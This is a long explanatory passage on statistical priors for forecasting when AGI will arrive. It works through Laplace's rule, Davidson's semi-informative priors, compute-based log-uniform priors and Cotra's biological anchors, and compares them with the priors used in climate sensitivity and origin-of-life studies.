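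The top row comes from *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, where Yudkowsky uses it against Humbali's appeals to humility. Humbali thinks that a less confident person should spread their probability more widely, which moves the median date further away. Yudkowsky asks about someone whose median is 50,000 years from now, perhaps because they know only that a sapient species takes at least 50,000 years to build AGI and have an ignorance prior over the total time. Humbali agrees that this person's distribution is even more spread out. But it also implies about 99% confidence that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years (the formula gives 98%), which Humbali has to admit sounds overconfident.

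Davidson defines the start date as the time before which failure is very weak evidence about the chance of success afterwards. By that definition, 50,000 years ago is a poor choice, since nobody was trying to build AGI for nearly all of that time and a constant rate would make its invention as likely in a Stone Age year as in a year today. He also considers starting in about 5000 BC, on the argument that people have wanted to automate their work since then. Counting every year equally from that date reduces the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to about 0.2%. He then weights each year by the world's population, economic growth or technological progress at the time, so that early years count for less. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then count as 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance rises to between 5% and 7%.

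Late start dates have the opposite problem. The rule starts from a 100% chance of success, and the shorter the record, the closer its forecast is to that. Counting from late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, gives a 71% chance of AGI in the next ten years. Sevilla and Erdil advise against using the formula when the record is much shorter than the forecast period.

One reason to start counting years in 2012 is that deep learning is a different enterprise from what came before, so earlier failures are weak evidence about it. A reason to start in 1956 is that researchers had the same goal throughout and might have reached it by another method. Both are good reasons, but they depend on opinions about how AI research works, so a forecaster can't choose between them from ignorance alone.

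### Davidson's repair

Davidson kept Laplace's coin tosses but opened up the assumptions to adjustment. His framework has four inputs: the start date, the trial definition (what counts as one attempt), the *first-trial probability*, and the number of *virtual successes*. The first-trial probability is the chance that the very first attempt succeeds, which Laplace's rule sets at 50%. The number of virtual successes controls how fast that chance falls as failures accumulate. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are s virtual successes, then after n failures the next trial succeeds with probability

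1/(N + n/s).

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a hundred years of effort fail. With one virtual success, the yearly chance falls to 1/200, an update Davidson thought about right. With ten, it falls only to 1/110, as if the forecaster had been nearly sure of the difficulty beforehand. With 0.1, it falls to 1/1,100. Davidson preferred to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes. Laplace's rule uses 1, and 0.5 corresponds to the r^(−1/2) prior.

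With one virtual success, the chance of AGI in the next m trials is m/(N − 1 + n + m). This is the continuous rule with N − 1 extra failed trials added to n. Davidson's central first-trial probability, 1/300 per year, therefore has the same effect as 299 extra years of failure before 1956. Seen from 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is then 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%. Seen from 2026, after six more years of failure and with only ten years left, the same inputs give 2.6%.

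The extra years deal with both of Davidson's objections. The chance of success in the first decade drops from 91% to about 3%. The length of a trial no longer matters if the forecaster adjusts the first-trial probability to match, for example by requiring a 10% chance of success in the first twenty years whatever the trial length. The start date also matters much less, because the 299 imaginary years outnumber the real ones. If Davidson counts from 2000 instead of 1956, his 4.2% rises only to 4.8%. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, the same change would raise the result from 12% to 19%.

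Laplace's assumption that every trial has the same chance of success remains. A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* objected that this might be tolerable over very short periods but not over the whole history of attempts to make something. Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic, since AGI was surely more likely to arrive in 1970 than in 1957. To see how much this matters, he tried a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty. In that model, the chance of success starts near zero, climbs for some decades and then slowly declines. He held the probability of success in the first hundred years at about 25%, and the probability for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. The change is modest because the model assumes only that at least one achievement is still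 missing, so it allows for the possibility that just one remains.

### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Davidson calls the 1/300 the most important input. The framework doesn't supply it, so he took it from *reference classes*, groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect.

He considered the most informative class to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed eleven successes in science and technology, with a median completion time of 75 years. To allow for people remembering successes better than failures, he suggested a 25% chance of success in a hundred years of effort, which corresponds to 1/300. A more optimistic reading, 50% in fifty years, gives about 1/50. He thought values below 1/3,000 were hard to justify, because they imply less than about a 3% chance in a century of serious work.

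Davidson also considered inventions that transformed work and society. If there have been two of these in history, and they are more likely in years of rapid technological progress, the yearly chance of AGI should be below about 1/130. To guard against forecasting too many revolutions, he imagined applying the same method to ten transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020. He expected fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive within ten years, which suggested a yearly chance of at most 1/100. He also looked at well-known mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians had solved at a rate of about one in 170 per year. This class had better data than the others, but he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

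He considered all these arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person might differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. His preferred range, from 1/1,000 to 1/100, gives 1.5% to 9% for 2036. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) likewise warns that the choice of reference classes greatly affects the conclusions.

The prior therefore depends on analogies again, this time with past technologies instead of brains. These are open to the objection in Yudkowsky's dialogue that the history of one thing gives a base rate for another only if the two are similar enough. The ignorance prior was supposed to avoid questions like whether AGI is similar enough to the eleven technologies on Davidson's list. But leaving out these reference classes doesn't make the number more neutral. The framework then falls back on Laplace's even chance of success in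 the first year, which hardly anyone believes. The 1/300 chance based on the reference classes is much easier to defend, as long as nobody presents it as ignorance.

### Years, researchers and compute

The continuous version of Laplace's rule gives an answer that doesn't depend on the length of a trial, but the forecaster must still choose which quantity t and d measure. Davidson tested how much this choice matters, using the same formula and the same 50% first-trial probability each time. Counting in years gives a 20% probability by 2036. Counting each researcher's year of work as a trial gives 71%, because he expected researchers to do more than twice as much work between 2020 and 2036 as they did between 1956 and 2020.

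For his own estimates, he defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. He used an economic model in which research becomes harder as a field advances, so that equal percentage increases in accumulated work produce equal percentage improvements in technology. He assumed that each 1% improvement has the same chance of producing AGI. He acknowledged that one could instead assign equal chances to equal absolute improvements, so the forecaster must again choose between a quantity and its logarithm, this time for the level of technology.

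Next he had to convert his yearly first-trial probability. The number of researchers in the United States had grown by about 4.3% a year since 1930, and he took this to be the growth his reference classes implicitly assumed. AI papers, his best measure of AI research, had grown by about 11% a year, so each calendar year contains as many 1% increases as two and a half years of 4.3% growth. The 64 years without AGI count as about 159, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

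Each of his compute trials is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute that anyone has used to train a system. To compare compute with research, he looked at image recognition, where algorithms had become 44 times as efficient in seven years, or about five and a half doublings. The total amount of AI research had doubled about once in that time, so he concluded that a doubling of research is worth roughly five doublings of compute. The largest run had grown by some 59 doublings between 1956, for which he assumed a dollar's worth of compute, and GPT-3 in 2020. Those doublings count as about 190 ordinary years of failure. If the largest run by 2036 cost $100 million, growth after 2020 would count as a further 37 years and the chance of AGI would be 7%. If it cost $100 billion, the chance would be 13%.

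Davidson's central estimate for compute is nevertheless 15%, because he averaged this method with three others. One assumes an even chance of success with the compute used in a lifetime of learning, and another assumes an even chance with the compute used by evolution. The third is a log-uniform prior that also relies on the figure for evolution. Three quarters of the weight in his highest central estimate therefore comes from methods that use biological anchors, as he acknowledges.

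| Trial definition | Low estimate for 2036 | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more compute in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 25% |

These forecasts date from 2021. They assume that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2020, and they rely on guesses about how fast research and spending would grow. Anyone repeating the calculation now should replace those guesses with the growth that has occurred since. Davidson combined the three clocks, along with a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, into an overall estimate of 8%.

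The framework also leaves out how capable current systems are. Davidson thought in 2021 that this made his near-term figures too high, since the systems of the time fell far short of AGI. The same omission would make the figures too low when systems were improving rapidly, because the framework counts every year before AGI as a complete failure.

### Why the framework has no log-uniform prior

The framework doesn't include the log-uniform prior as a special case, even though compute trials are equal steps on a logarithmic scale. Davidson explains in an appendix that the probability that a given trial will be the first success always declines from one trial to the next in his framework, instead of staying constant as it would under a log-uniform prior. With one virtual success, this probability has fallen to a quarter of its initial value by the time the cumulative probability reaches 50%.

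The two approaches also change the probability of success in opposite directions after failure. With limits of 10^26 and 10^41 FLOP, the log-uniform prior gives the first order of magnitude a 1/15 chance of being enough, and after ten failures the chance for the next one rises to 1/5. If Davidson's framework treats each order of magnitude as one trial, with a first-trial probability of 1/15 and one virtual success, the chance falls to 1/25 after the same ten failures. A forecaster who trusts the upper limit should become more hopeful as the remaining range shrinks, but without a limit, the failures should be taken as evidence that the problem is harder than it looked.

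Davidson advises against uniform and log-uniform distributions unless there is an end point by which AGI will probably exist. If the end point is arbitrary, the probability of success in each trial is arbitrary too, and it drops abruptly to zero after the end point. For example, under a log-uniform prior over years with an end point of 1,000 years in total, the chance of AGI in the next ten years after 70 years of failure is log(80/70)/log(1000/70), or 5%. With an end point of 10,000 years it is 2.7%, and with a million years it is 1.4%.

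He made an exception for compute because evolution offered a possible end point. His log-uniform prior gave a 22% chance of AGI by 2036, the highest of the four compute estimates. His own framework gave 18% when he set the median at the same evolutionary figure, and 11% when he left biology out and relied on the reference classes.

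## What compute priors imply for dates

A prior over compute yields dates through the formula F(C(t)), the probability that advanced AI is affordable by year t. To find the probability that it becomes affordable during one particular year, count compute in orders of magnitude and multiply:

probability for the year = probability per order of magnitude × orders of magnitude gained that year.

This is the change-of-variables formula from the cube factory, with dates in place of volumes. If the prior is not flat over the range of compute that developers cross that year, the formula uses its average over that range. Under the log-uniform prior from 10^26 to 10^41 FLOP, each order of magnitude has a probability of 6.7%. If the largest affordable run grows tenfold every two years, it grows by half an order of magnitude a year, so each year has a probability of 3.3%.

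If compute grows exponentially at a steady rate, a log-uniform prior over compute becomes a uniform prior over dates. Compute grows by the same number of orders of magnitude each year, so each year gets the same 3.3% probability until compute reaches the upper limit thirty years later. The growth rate and the upper limit determine the last possible year.

### Current growth rates

Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold.

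Better algorithms add to this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, on which the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They assumed that within a family of models trained by the same recipe, capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

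capability = k ln F + b.

The slope k measures how much extra compute increases capability, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. k averaged 0.168 across three families of LLaMA models, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

That figure is very uncertain, mainly because k is. The LLaMA 2 family implies a fourfold gain per year and the LLaMA 3.1 family a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Following the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models raises the central estimate to ninefold.

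If physical compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows sixfold, effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, or by 1.48 orders of magnitude. The table combines this rate and three others with the log-uniform prior from 10^26 to 10^41 FLOP. It uses 2026 as the base year for algorithms and assumes that the largest run so far took 10^26 FLOP.

| Yearly growth in compute | Orders of magnitude per year | Probability for each year | Median wait |
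|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold (effective, as Cotra and Davidson assumed) | 0.56 | 3.7% | 13.5 years |
| 5-fold (physical compute only) | 0.70 | 4.7% | 10.7 years |
| 10.7-fold (effective, as reported by Astral Codex Ten) | 1.03 | 6.9% | 7.3 years |
| 30-fold (physical compute times Ho's central estimate) | 1.48 | 9.8% | 5.1 years |

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Starting from that figure instead of 10^26 would shorten the waits by a few months.

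The prior is the same in every row, yet the median wait varies by more than eight years. If efficiency improved fiftyfold a year, the top of Ho's range, each year would get 16% of the probability and the median wait would be about three years.

### The four priors on one growth path

The choice of variable matters even when growth is fixed. Here are the four priors compared earlier, with the same limits and thirtyfold growth from the end of 2026.

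| Variable with a flat density | Chance within one year | Chance within five years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | about 3 × 10^-14 | about 2 × 10^-8 | 9.9 years |
| Logarithm of FLOP | 10% | 49% | 5.1 years |
| Logarithm of the exponent | 12% | 55% | 4.5 years |
| 1/FLOP | 97% | over 99.99% | 11 weeks |

With a flat density over FLOP, each year is thirty times as probable as the year before, so the last year before the limit has 97% of the probability. A flat density over 1/FLOP reverses this, giving the first year 97% and making each later year a thirtieth as probable as the one before. Under the log-log prior, the probability per year falls gradually, from 12% in the first year to 8% in the last.

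The median dates all fall within ten years of each other, even though the median compute requirements differ by a factor of more than 10^14. They are close because of the assumed growth rate, not because the priors agree. At thirtyfold annual growth in compute, developers would cross the whole range of requirements in about ten years, so no prior confined to that range could give a later date. At the 3.6-fold annual growth that Cotra assumed, crossing it would take 27 years, and the median dates would be further apart.

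Thirtyfold growth is unlikely to last that long, because ten years of fivefold annual growth in physical compute would make the largest run about ten million times as large as today's.

### Fast years and slow years

As an invented example, suppose effective compute grows by 1.5 orders of magnitude a year for four years and by 0.3 a year after that. Under the log-uniform prior, each of the four fast years gets 10% of the probability, and each of the next thirty years gets 2%. The fast years together get 40% of the probability, although they are only 12% of the time.

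In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman said that the compute used to train AI systems had grown by perhaps 24 orders of magnitude since 1952. A little more than half of that growth came before 2010, so developers had since been crossing orders of magnitude about four times as fast. In the 2000s, he would have started with a "pretty uniformish prior" over the compute needed for AGI, with weight on 10^25, 10^30 and 10^35 operations. Because nothing in 2005 looked like the verge of AGI, he would also have lowered his probability for the following five or ten years. But he expected the current expansion to cover about half of the remaining orders of magnitude within roughly ten years, so he had to put about half of his probability on that range, assuming that people will build AGI at some point.

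The argument reached a wider audience through Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024. He argues that uncertainty about what AGI requires should be spread over orders of magnitude of effective compute, not over years. He had earlier spread it over many decades and thought it a fallacy to concentrate so much probability on his own, since people so often believe that they live at a special time. Moore's law, the historical trend in chip performance, delivered at best 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade, and he expected more than ten in the 2020s. At 6.7% per order of magnitude, a decade of Moore's law gets a probability of 7% to 10%, and a decade with ten orders of magnitude gets 67%.

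Aschenbrenner gives three reasons why the pace should drop in the early 2030s. Once spending on a single cluster of chips reaches roughly a trillion dollars, it can grow only about as fast as the economy. Designers can specialize chips for AI only once. And research effort can't keep growing so fast when most talented people already work on AI.

The arithmetic is right, and it answers the worry about special times. A decade in which developers cross ten orders of magnitude is unusual, regardless of who lives in it. But the conclusion depends on the choice of variable. On the invented path above, a flat density over FLOP gives the four fast years a probability of one in a billion, while spreading probability evenly over the 34 years gives them 12%. The case for using orders of magnitude again depends on evidence that each doubling of compute brings similar gains, not on ignorance.

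Shulman also needed an upper limit for the range, because half of the remaining distance is undefined without one. With an upper limit of 10^60 FLOP, the four fast years get a probability of 18% instead of 40%. He based his upper limit on brute-force evolution with some simple shortcuts, and his lower limit on his doubt that AI could work with a tiny fraction of an insect brain's computation. Both limits are biological, so a forecaster who rejects biological anchors can't use the argument unchanged.

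The argument is also better evidence for the most likely year than for the median. In the invented example, any fast year is five times as likely as any slow year, but the median is nine years away, well into the slow period. If the fast years pass without success, the median wait is then fifteen more years. Aschenbrenner accepts that people can reasonably disagree about the median, and insists only that the most probable year should fall around the end of the decade.

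How sharply growth in training compute will slow is an empirical question. Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips only while developers train for longer or take a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. If nothing else changed, growth in physical compute would then fall from fivefold to 3.6-fold a year. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. It expects growth in the top laboratories' compute to depend more closely on total chip production once they hold a large share of the world's chips. Speeding up that production would be hard because capital spending on AI is already approaching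 a trillion dollars a year.

If a forecaster counts only physical compute, the yearly probability would drop from 4.7% to 2.7% as growth slowed from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, though, the probability based on effective compute would drop only from 9.8% to 7.8%. The slowdown argument therefore depends mostly on algorithmic progress, which Aschenbrenner considered the hardest part to predict. Ho and colleagues mention that AI systems might speed up algorithmic research, in which case the period of fast growth might not end when money runs short.

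### When physical and effective compute diverge

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capabilities. He also reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. As backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, this figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" leaves room for exceptions and guesses that the largest Claude models took around 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

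Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and was not advanced AI. For a forecaster whose prior is over physical FLOP, this ruled out every requirement up to that amount. The forecaster would therefore learn nothing more if a 2026 model trained with 10^26 FLOP also fell short, even though models had improved since Grok 4.

Effective compute, which also counts gains in algorithmic efficiency, has grown much faster than physical compute. With 2020 as the base year and a sixfold gain each year, algorithms were about 47,000 times as efficient in 2026, so a 10^26 FLOP training run that year counts as nearly 5 × 10^30. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020. From GPT-3 to the 2026 run, physical compute grew by 3 orders of magnitude and effective compute by 7.7. At 5% per order of magnitude, the physical growth uses up 15% of the prior and the effective growth uses up 38%.

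A compute requirement is defined for a given level of algorithms, so the consistent approach is to project effective compute, which counts algorithmic progress as well as growth in physical compute. Someone who puts a prior on physical FLOP and projects only physical growth implicitly assumes that algorithms stop improving.

A forecast based on effective compute needs to state a base year, because the choice of year can change the result considerably. Suppose one forecaster means 10^26 to 10^41 FLOP with 2020 algorithms and another means the same range with 2026 algorithms. On the first forecaster's scale, developers have already reached about 10^30.7 FLOP and have 10.3 orders of magnitude left. If effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, each coming year gets 14% of the probability and the median wait is three and a half years. On the second forecaster's scale, developers are still at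 the bottom of the range, so each year gets 9.8% and the median wait is five years.

The disagreement disappears if the forecasters convert their limits. Dividing both of the first forecaster's limits by 47,000 gives a range from 10^21.3 to 10^36.3 in 2026 terms, and a log-uniform prior over that range gives the same dates as before. (The log-log prior changes when the unit does, but here only by about two weeks.)

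Converting an upper limit based on evolution is harder to justify, because evolution didn't use the algorithms of any particular year. If 10^41 FLOP is enough to repeat evolution, that is equally true in 2020 and 2026. Dividing the figure by 47,000 assumes that the methods that reduced the compute needed to train language models would reduce the compute needed to rerun evolution by the same factor. Cotra partly allowed for this by setting a different limit on algorithmic progress for each of her anchors. Ho and colleagues raise a related doubt about their own estimate, because efficiency may improve faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. If so, no single multiplier converts one year's FLOP into another's.

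The size of the multiplier is also uncertain. An annual multiplier between one (no gain) and fifty compounds over six years to a gain of zero to ten orders of magnitude, a range two thirds as wide as the whole prior.

A narrower estimate of growth in effective compute comes from the capability of frontier models, which has risen by 0.55 a year on Ho's scale. Dividing by k converts this to about 26-fold growth in effective compute a year, close to the thirtyfold figure from the two separate trends. The highest and lowest values of k for the three families give roughly 16-fold and 100-fold. This method has the advantage of not needing estimates of how much compute the frontier models used. Kaplan says that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. Nesov, for example, had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for a group of Claude models and cut his estimate after Anthropic's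 announcement.

The drawback is that effective compute becomes a measure of capability expressed in FLOP. A log-uniform prior over effective compute is then equivalent to a flat prior over the capability scale, and different scales give different answers. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Effective compute therefore barely grew from one model to the next if measured by pretraining loss, but grew steadily if measured by the index.

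In 2026 the two measures diverged in the other direction. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of thirteen models on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. If a given fall in loss always took the same number of orders of magnitude of effective compute, OpenAI's effective compute would now be growing by about ten orders of magnitude a year, and developers would reach the end of the log-uniform prior in eighteen months. But Radar Digital reports that measures of capability showed no equivalent acceleration.

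gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an undramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused computing power to exploit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thinks that gains in efficiency account for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. These views are compatible. If gw is right, the recent rate is a burst, and a forecaster should count the orders of magnitude it added without projecting the rate into later years.

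### Cotra's dates and what went wrong with them

Cotra's 2020 forecast gives advanced AI about a 2% chance of arriving in each year between 2030 and 2050, but only 0.6% in each year of the following half century. The yearly chance drops because compute growth slows in her projection, as spending reaches its cap and the price of computation levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude.

Critics focused on the price of computation. The blogger Nostalgebraist recalculated Cotra's probability for 2100 under weaker assumptions about hardware. It was 34% if computers never improved again, and 52% if they improved by a factor of 144 and then by a further factor of six. Cotra's own assumption, a further ten-thousand-fold improvement, gave the original 78%. Nostalgebraist concluded that the elaborate model's results depended largely on the assumption that Moore's law would continue.

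The rise from 34% to 52% came from an improvement of 144 times six, or nearly three orders of magnitude, and the rise from 52% to 78% came from another four orders of magnitude. Dan Luu, a programmer who writes about forecasters' track records, had attributed the first rise to the factor of six alone. A forecast that changed so much in response to a factor of six would be hard to take seriously. A commenter traced the misreading to the original wording, and Luu corrected his post.

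Read correctly, the figures are almost what a log-uniform prior would give. The first step adds 18 percentage points over 2.9 orders of magnitude and the second adds 26 over four, so both come to a little over 6% per order of magnitude. The combined distribution from the six anchors was broad enough to behave much like an ignorance prior with similar limits. The commenter made the same point, saying that a loose reading of the report gives about 5% per order of magnitude. Seven orders of magnitude is also a lot of uncertainty about hardware, and the commenter pointed out that resolving it would matter far less for the next ten or twenty years than for 2100.

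Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective finds that Cotra's forecast was fairly close on spending and the price of computation, but far too low on algorithmic progress. A smaller mistake was leaving out the growing length of training runs. Cotra and Davidson put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, or 0.11 orders of magnitude, when it was closer to 200%, or 0.48 orders of magnitude. At 6% per order of magnitude, a decade of algorithmic progress adds 29 percentage points rather than 7.

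Cotra started mainly from the 44-fold gain in image recognition that Davidson also used, which is equivalent to halving the required compute every 16 months, but she assumed a slower rate. She reasoned that researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative system that nobody has built, and that such a system might need progress on several separate problems. She warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found the simple improvements.

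The choice of anchors mattered less than the arguments about it suggested. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network trained on tasks that last hours or days, hardly changes the dates, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. The high and low ends would not cancel in a prior as lopsided as a flat density over FLOP. But among priors centred near the middle of the range, an error in the growth rate can easily shift the dates more than a poor choice of prior.

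Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had criticized the model earlier for treating growth rates as fixed despite their uncertainty. Cotra's model used a wide distribution for the compute requirement but a fixed rate of efficiency improvement, which is one reason it gave less than 10% to dates as early as today's typical forecasts. Under the conversion formula, a log-uniform prior from 10^26 to 10^41 FLOP and 3.6-fold annual growth give each year a 3.7% probability. A forecaster who allowed a one-in-three chance of 10.7-fold growth would have raised that to 4.8% for the early years, without changing the prior over compute.

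## How far evidence removes the dependence on the prior

Two people who start with different priors usually come to agree as evidence accumulates. Suppose they are estimating a coin's chance of landing heads. One uses Laplace's flat prior, which works like having already seen one head and one tail. The other suspects a bias toward heads and starts as if they had seen ten heads and two tails. After six heads in ten tosses, their estimates are 58% and 73%, but after 600 heads in a thousand tosses, they are 60.0% and 60.3%.

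Bayes' rule explains the agreement. A person's density after the evidence is proportional to their prior density times the *likelihood*, which is the probability of that evidence if the quantity had a given value. Six hundred heads in a thousand tosses would be very unlikely unless the chance of heads were close to 60%. Any reasonably smooth prior is almost flat over such a narrow range.

Vague evidence leaves the conclusion dependent on the prior. Annan and Hargreaves (2020), in *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models*, describe an experimenter who drops a stone from the height of a colleague's head and times the fall with a stopwatch that is typically off by a quarter of a second. The stopwatch shows 0.6 seconds. Someone who took this reading at face value would give the colleague a 16% chance of being less than 60 cm tall. Someone who combined it with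 the known heights of British men would end up with the same distribution they started with, to two decimal places. The likelihood varies by less than 1% between 1.6 and 1.9 metres, so the reading barely helps to distinguish one ordinary height from another.

### What failed training runs rule out

A failed training run is even less precise evidence. If a run of 10^26 FLOP does not produce advanced AI, the requirement must be higher than that. But the run would have failed whether the requirement was 10^27 or 10^40 FLOP, so its failure is not evidence for one figure over the other.

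For example, a log-uniform prior from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP gives each order of magnitude a probability of 5.9%. Once runs of 10^26 FLOP have failed to produce advanced AI, each remaining order of magnitude has a probability of 6.7%. These probabilities all grow by the same factor, so their ratios are still the ones the forecaster assumed at the start.

More failures wouldn't make forecasters' estimates converge either. The table shows the chance, under each of the four priors compared earlier, that the next four orders of magnitude of compute are enough, after failed runs of three different sizes.

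| Variable with a flat density | After failure at 10^26 | After failure at 10^30 | After failure at 10^34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | about 10^-11 | about 10^-7 | 0.1% |
| Logarithm of FLOP | 27% | 36% | 57% |
| Logarithm of the exponent | 31% | 40% | 59% |
| 1/FLOP | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.99% |

Someone who held the last of these priors would be almost sure of success every time, however often they had been wrong.

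A forecaster could treat the priors themselves as hypotheses. Suppose they gave the four priors equal weight before any run above 10^24 FLOP. The flat prior over 1/FLOP gave a 99% chance that 10^26 would be enough, so the failure at 10^26 cuts its weight from 25% to 0.4%. But the evidence barely separates the log-uniform and log-log priors, because both gave failure a probability of more than 80%. Failures always shift weight toward more pessimistic priors, however absurd the reason for their pessimism. The largest weight, 36%, therefore goes to the flat density over FLOP, under which failure was nearly certain and would remain so up to about 10^39 FLOP.

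### Climate sensitivity

Better evidence than this can still leave the prior with a lot of influence. Climate scientists have argued for two decades about *climate sensitivity*, which is how much the Earth would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. They can also describe the same property by the *feedback parameter*, which measures how much more heat the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. The sensitivity in degrees is about 3.7 divided by the feedback parameter, so the two are related in the same way as FLOP and 1/FLOP.

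Frame, Booth and colleagues showed in *Constraining climate forecasts* (2005) that any probabilistic estimate of climate sensitivity depends critically on the investigators' prior assumptions as well as on observations. Annan and Hargreaves later measured this effect for three kinds of evidence. They used one prior that was flat in sensitivity, one that was flat in feedback, and a compromise with a long tail in both variables (half of a bell-like curve called a Cauchy distribution). The table gives the 5th to 95th percentile range in degrees Celsius.

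| Evidence | Flat in sensitivity | Flat in feedback | Half-Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly changes in temperature and the planet's heat balance | 1.2–6.9 | 1.1–3.2 | 1.2–5.2 |
| Warming since the nineteenth century | 1.2–6.3 | 1.0–3.1 | 1.1–5.0 |
| The last ice age | 1.0–4.2 | 0.5–3.0 | 1.0–3.8 |

The lower ends mostly agree, but the upper ends differ. In the first row, the feedback parameter estimated from the observations is 2.3 ± 0.7. A sensitivity of 10 °C corresponds to a feedback of 0.37 and a sensitivity of 100 °C to 0.037, and these can hardly be distinguished with so much uncertainty. The likelihood therefore levels off at high sensitivities, so under a prior that is flat in sensitivity, extending the range upward keeps adding probability there. Annan and Hargreaves ended the range at 10 °C, which was the usual choice. If they had ended it at 100 °C, the 95th percentile would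 have been above 70 °C with the same observations.

According to Annan (2006) in *comment on frame et al*, Frame and colleagues thought the purpose of a forecast could determine the prior, which should be flat in whatever variable one wants to estimate. Annan objected that this rule contradicts itself. Suppose a measurement gives X = 2 with a typical error of 0.5. Someone estimating X gets a 2.3% chance that X exceeds 3, while someone estimating X⁴ gets a 7.8% chance that X⁴ exceeds 81, which is the same event. An AI forecaster who followed the rule would likewise need a flat prior over FLOP when asked about FLOP and a flat prior over years when asked about dates.

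*Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* (Curry 2011) discusses a paper in which Annan and Hargreaves replaced flat priors with distributions that reflected reasonable expert opinion. Their 95% limit for climate sensitivity was then close to 4 °C. Curry, a climate scientist, was not persuaded, because she thought neither experts nor Bayesian methods were adequate when ignorance was so deep.

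More evidence eventually narrowed the range for climate sensitivity. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues combined the historical record, past climates and the physics of individual feedbacks in *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence* (2020). They found a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C, which stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C when they varied their assumptions in plausible ways. All three kinds of evidence fit poorly with a sensitivity below 2 °C, and past climates were the strongest evidence against one above 4.5 °C. The improvement therefore came partly from evidence about the end of the range where the priors had disagreed most. For the compute requirement, the priors disagree most at the high end, and failed runs can't rule out high values.

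### The origin of life

In 2012 the astrophysicists David Spiegel and Edwin Turner examined how strongly life's appearance on Earth, fairly soon after the planet became habitable, suggests that life starts easily. They tried priors that were flat in the rate at which life arises, in its logarithm and in its reciprocal, and found that the choice of prior dominated the answer. The early start is limited evidence because life has arisen only once as far as anyone knows, and nobody would be here to notice if it had arisen too late for intelligence to evolve.

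A simplified version with round numbers shows why. Suppose life arose within 0.3 billion years, and had to arise within 1.5 billion years to leave time for observers. If life arises at a rate of r times per billion years, the probability that observers find such an early start is

(1 − e^(−0.3r)) ÷ (1 − e^(−1.5r)).

This is close to 1 when r is large. When r is tiny it is 0.3/1.5, or 20%, because an event that was very unlikely to happen is equally likely to fall anywhere in the permitted period if it does happen there. The early start can therefore favor a fast rate over a slow one by at most five to one, however slow the slow rate is.

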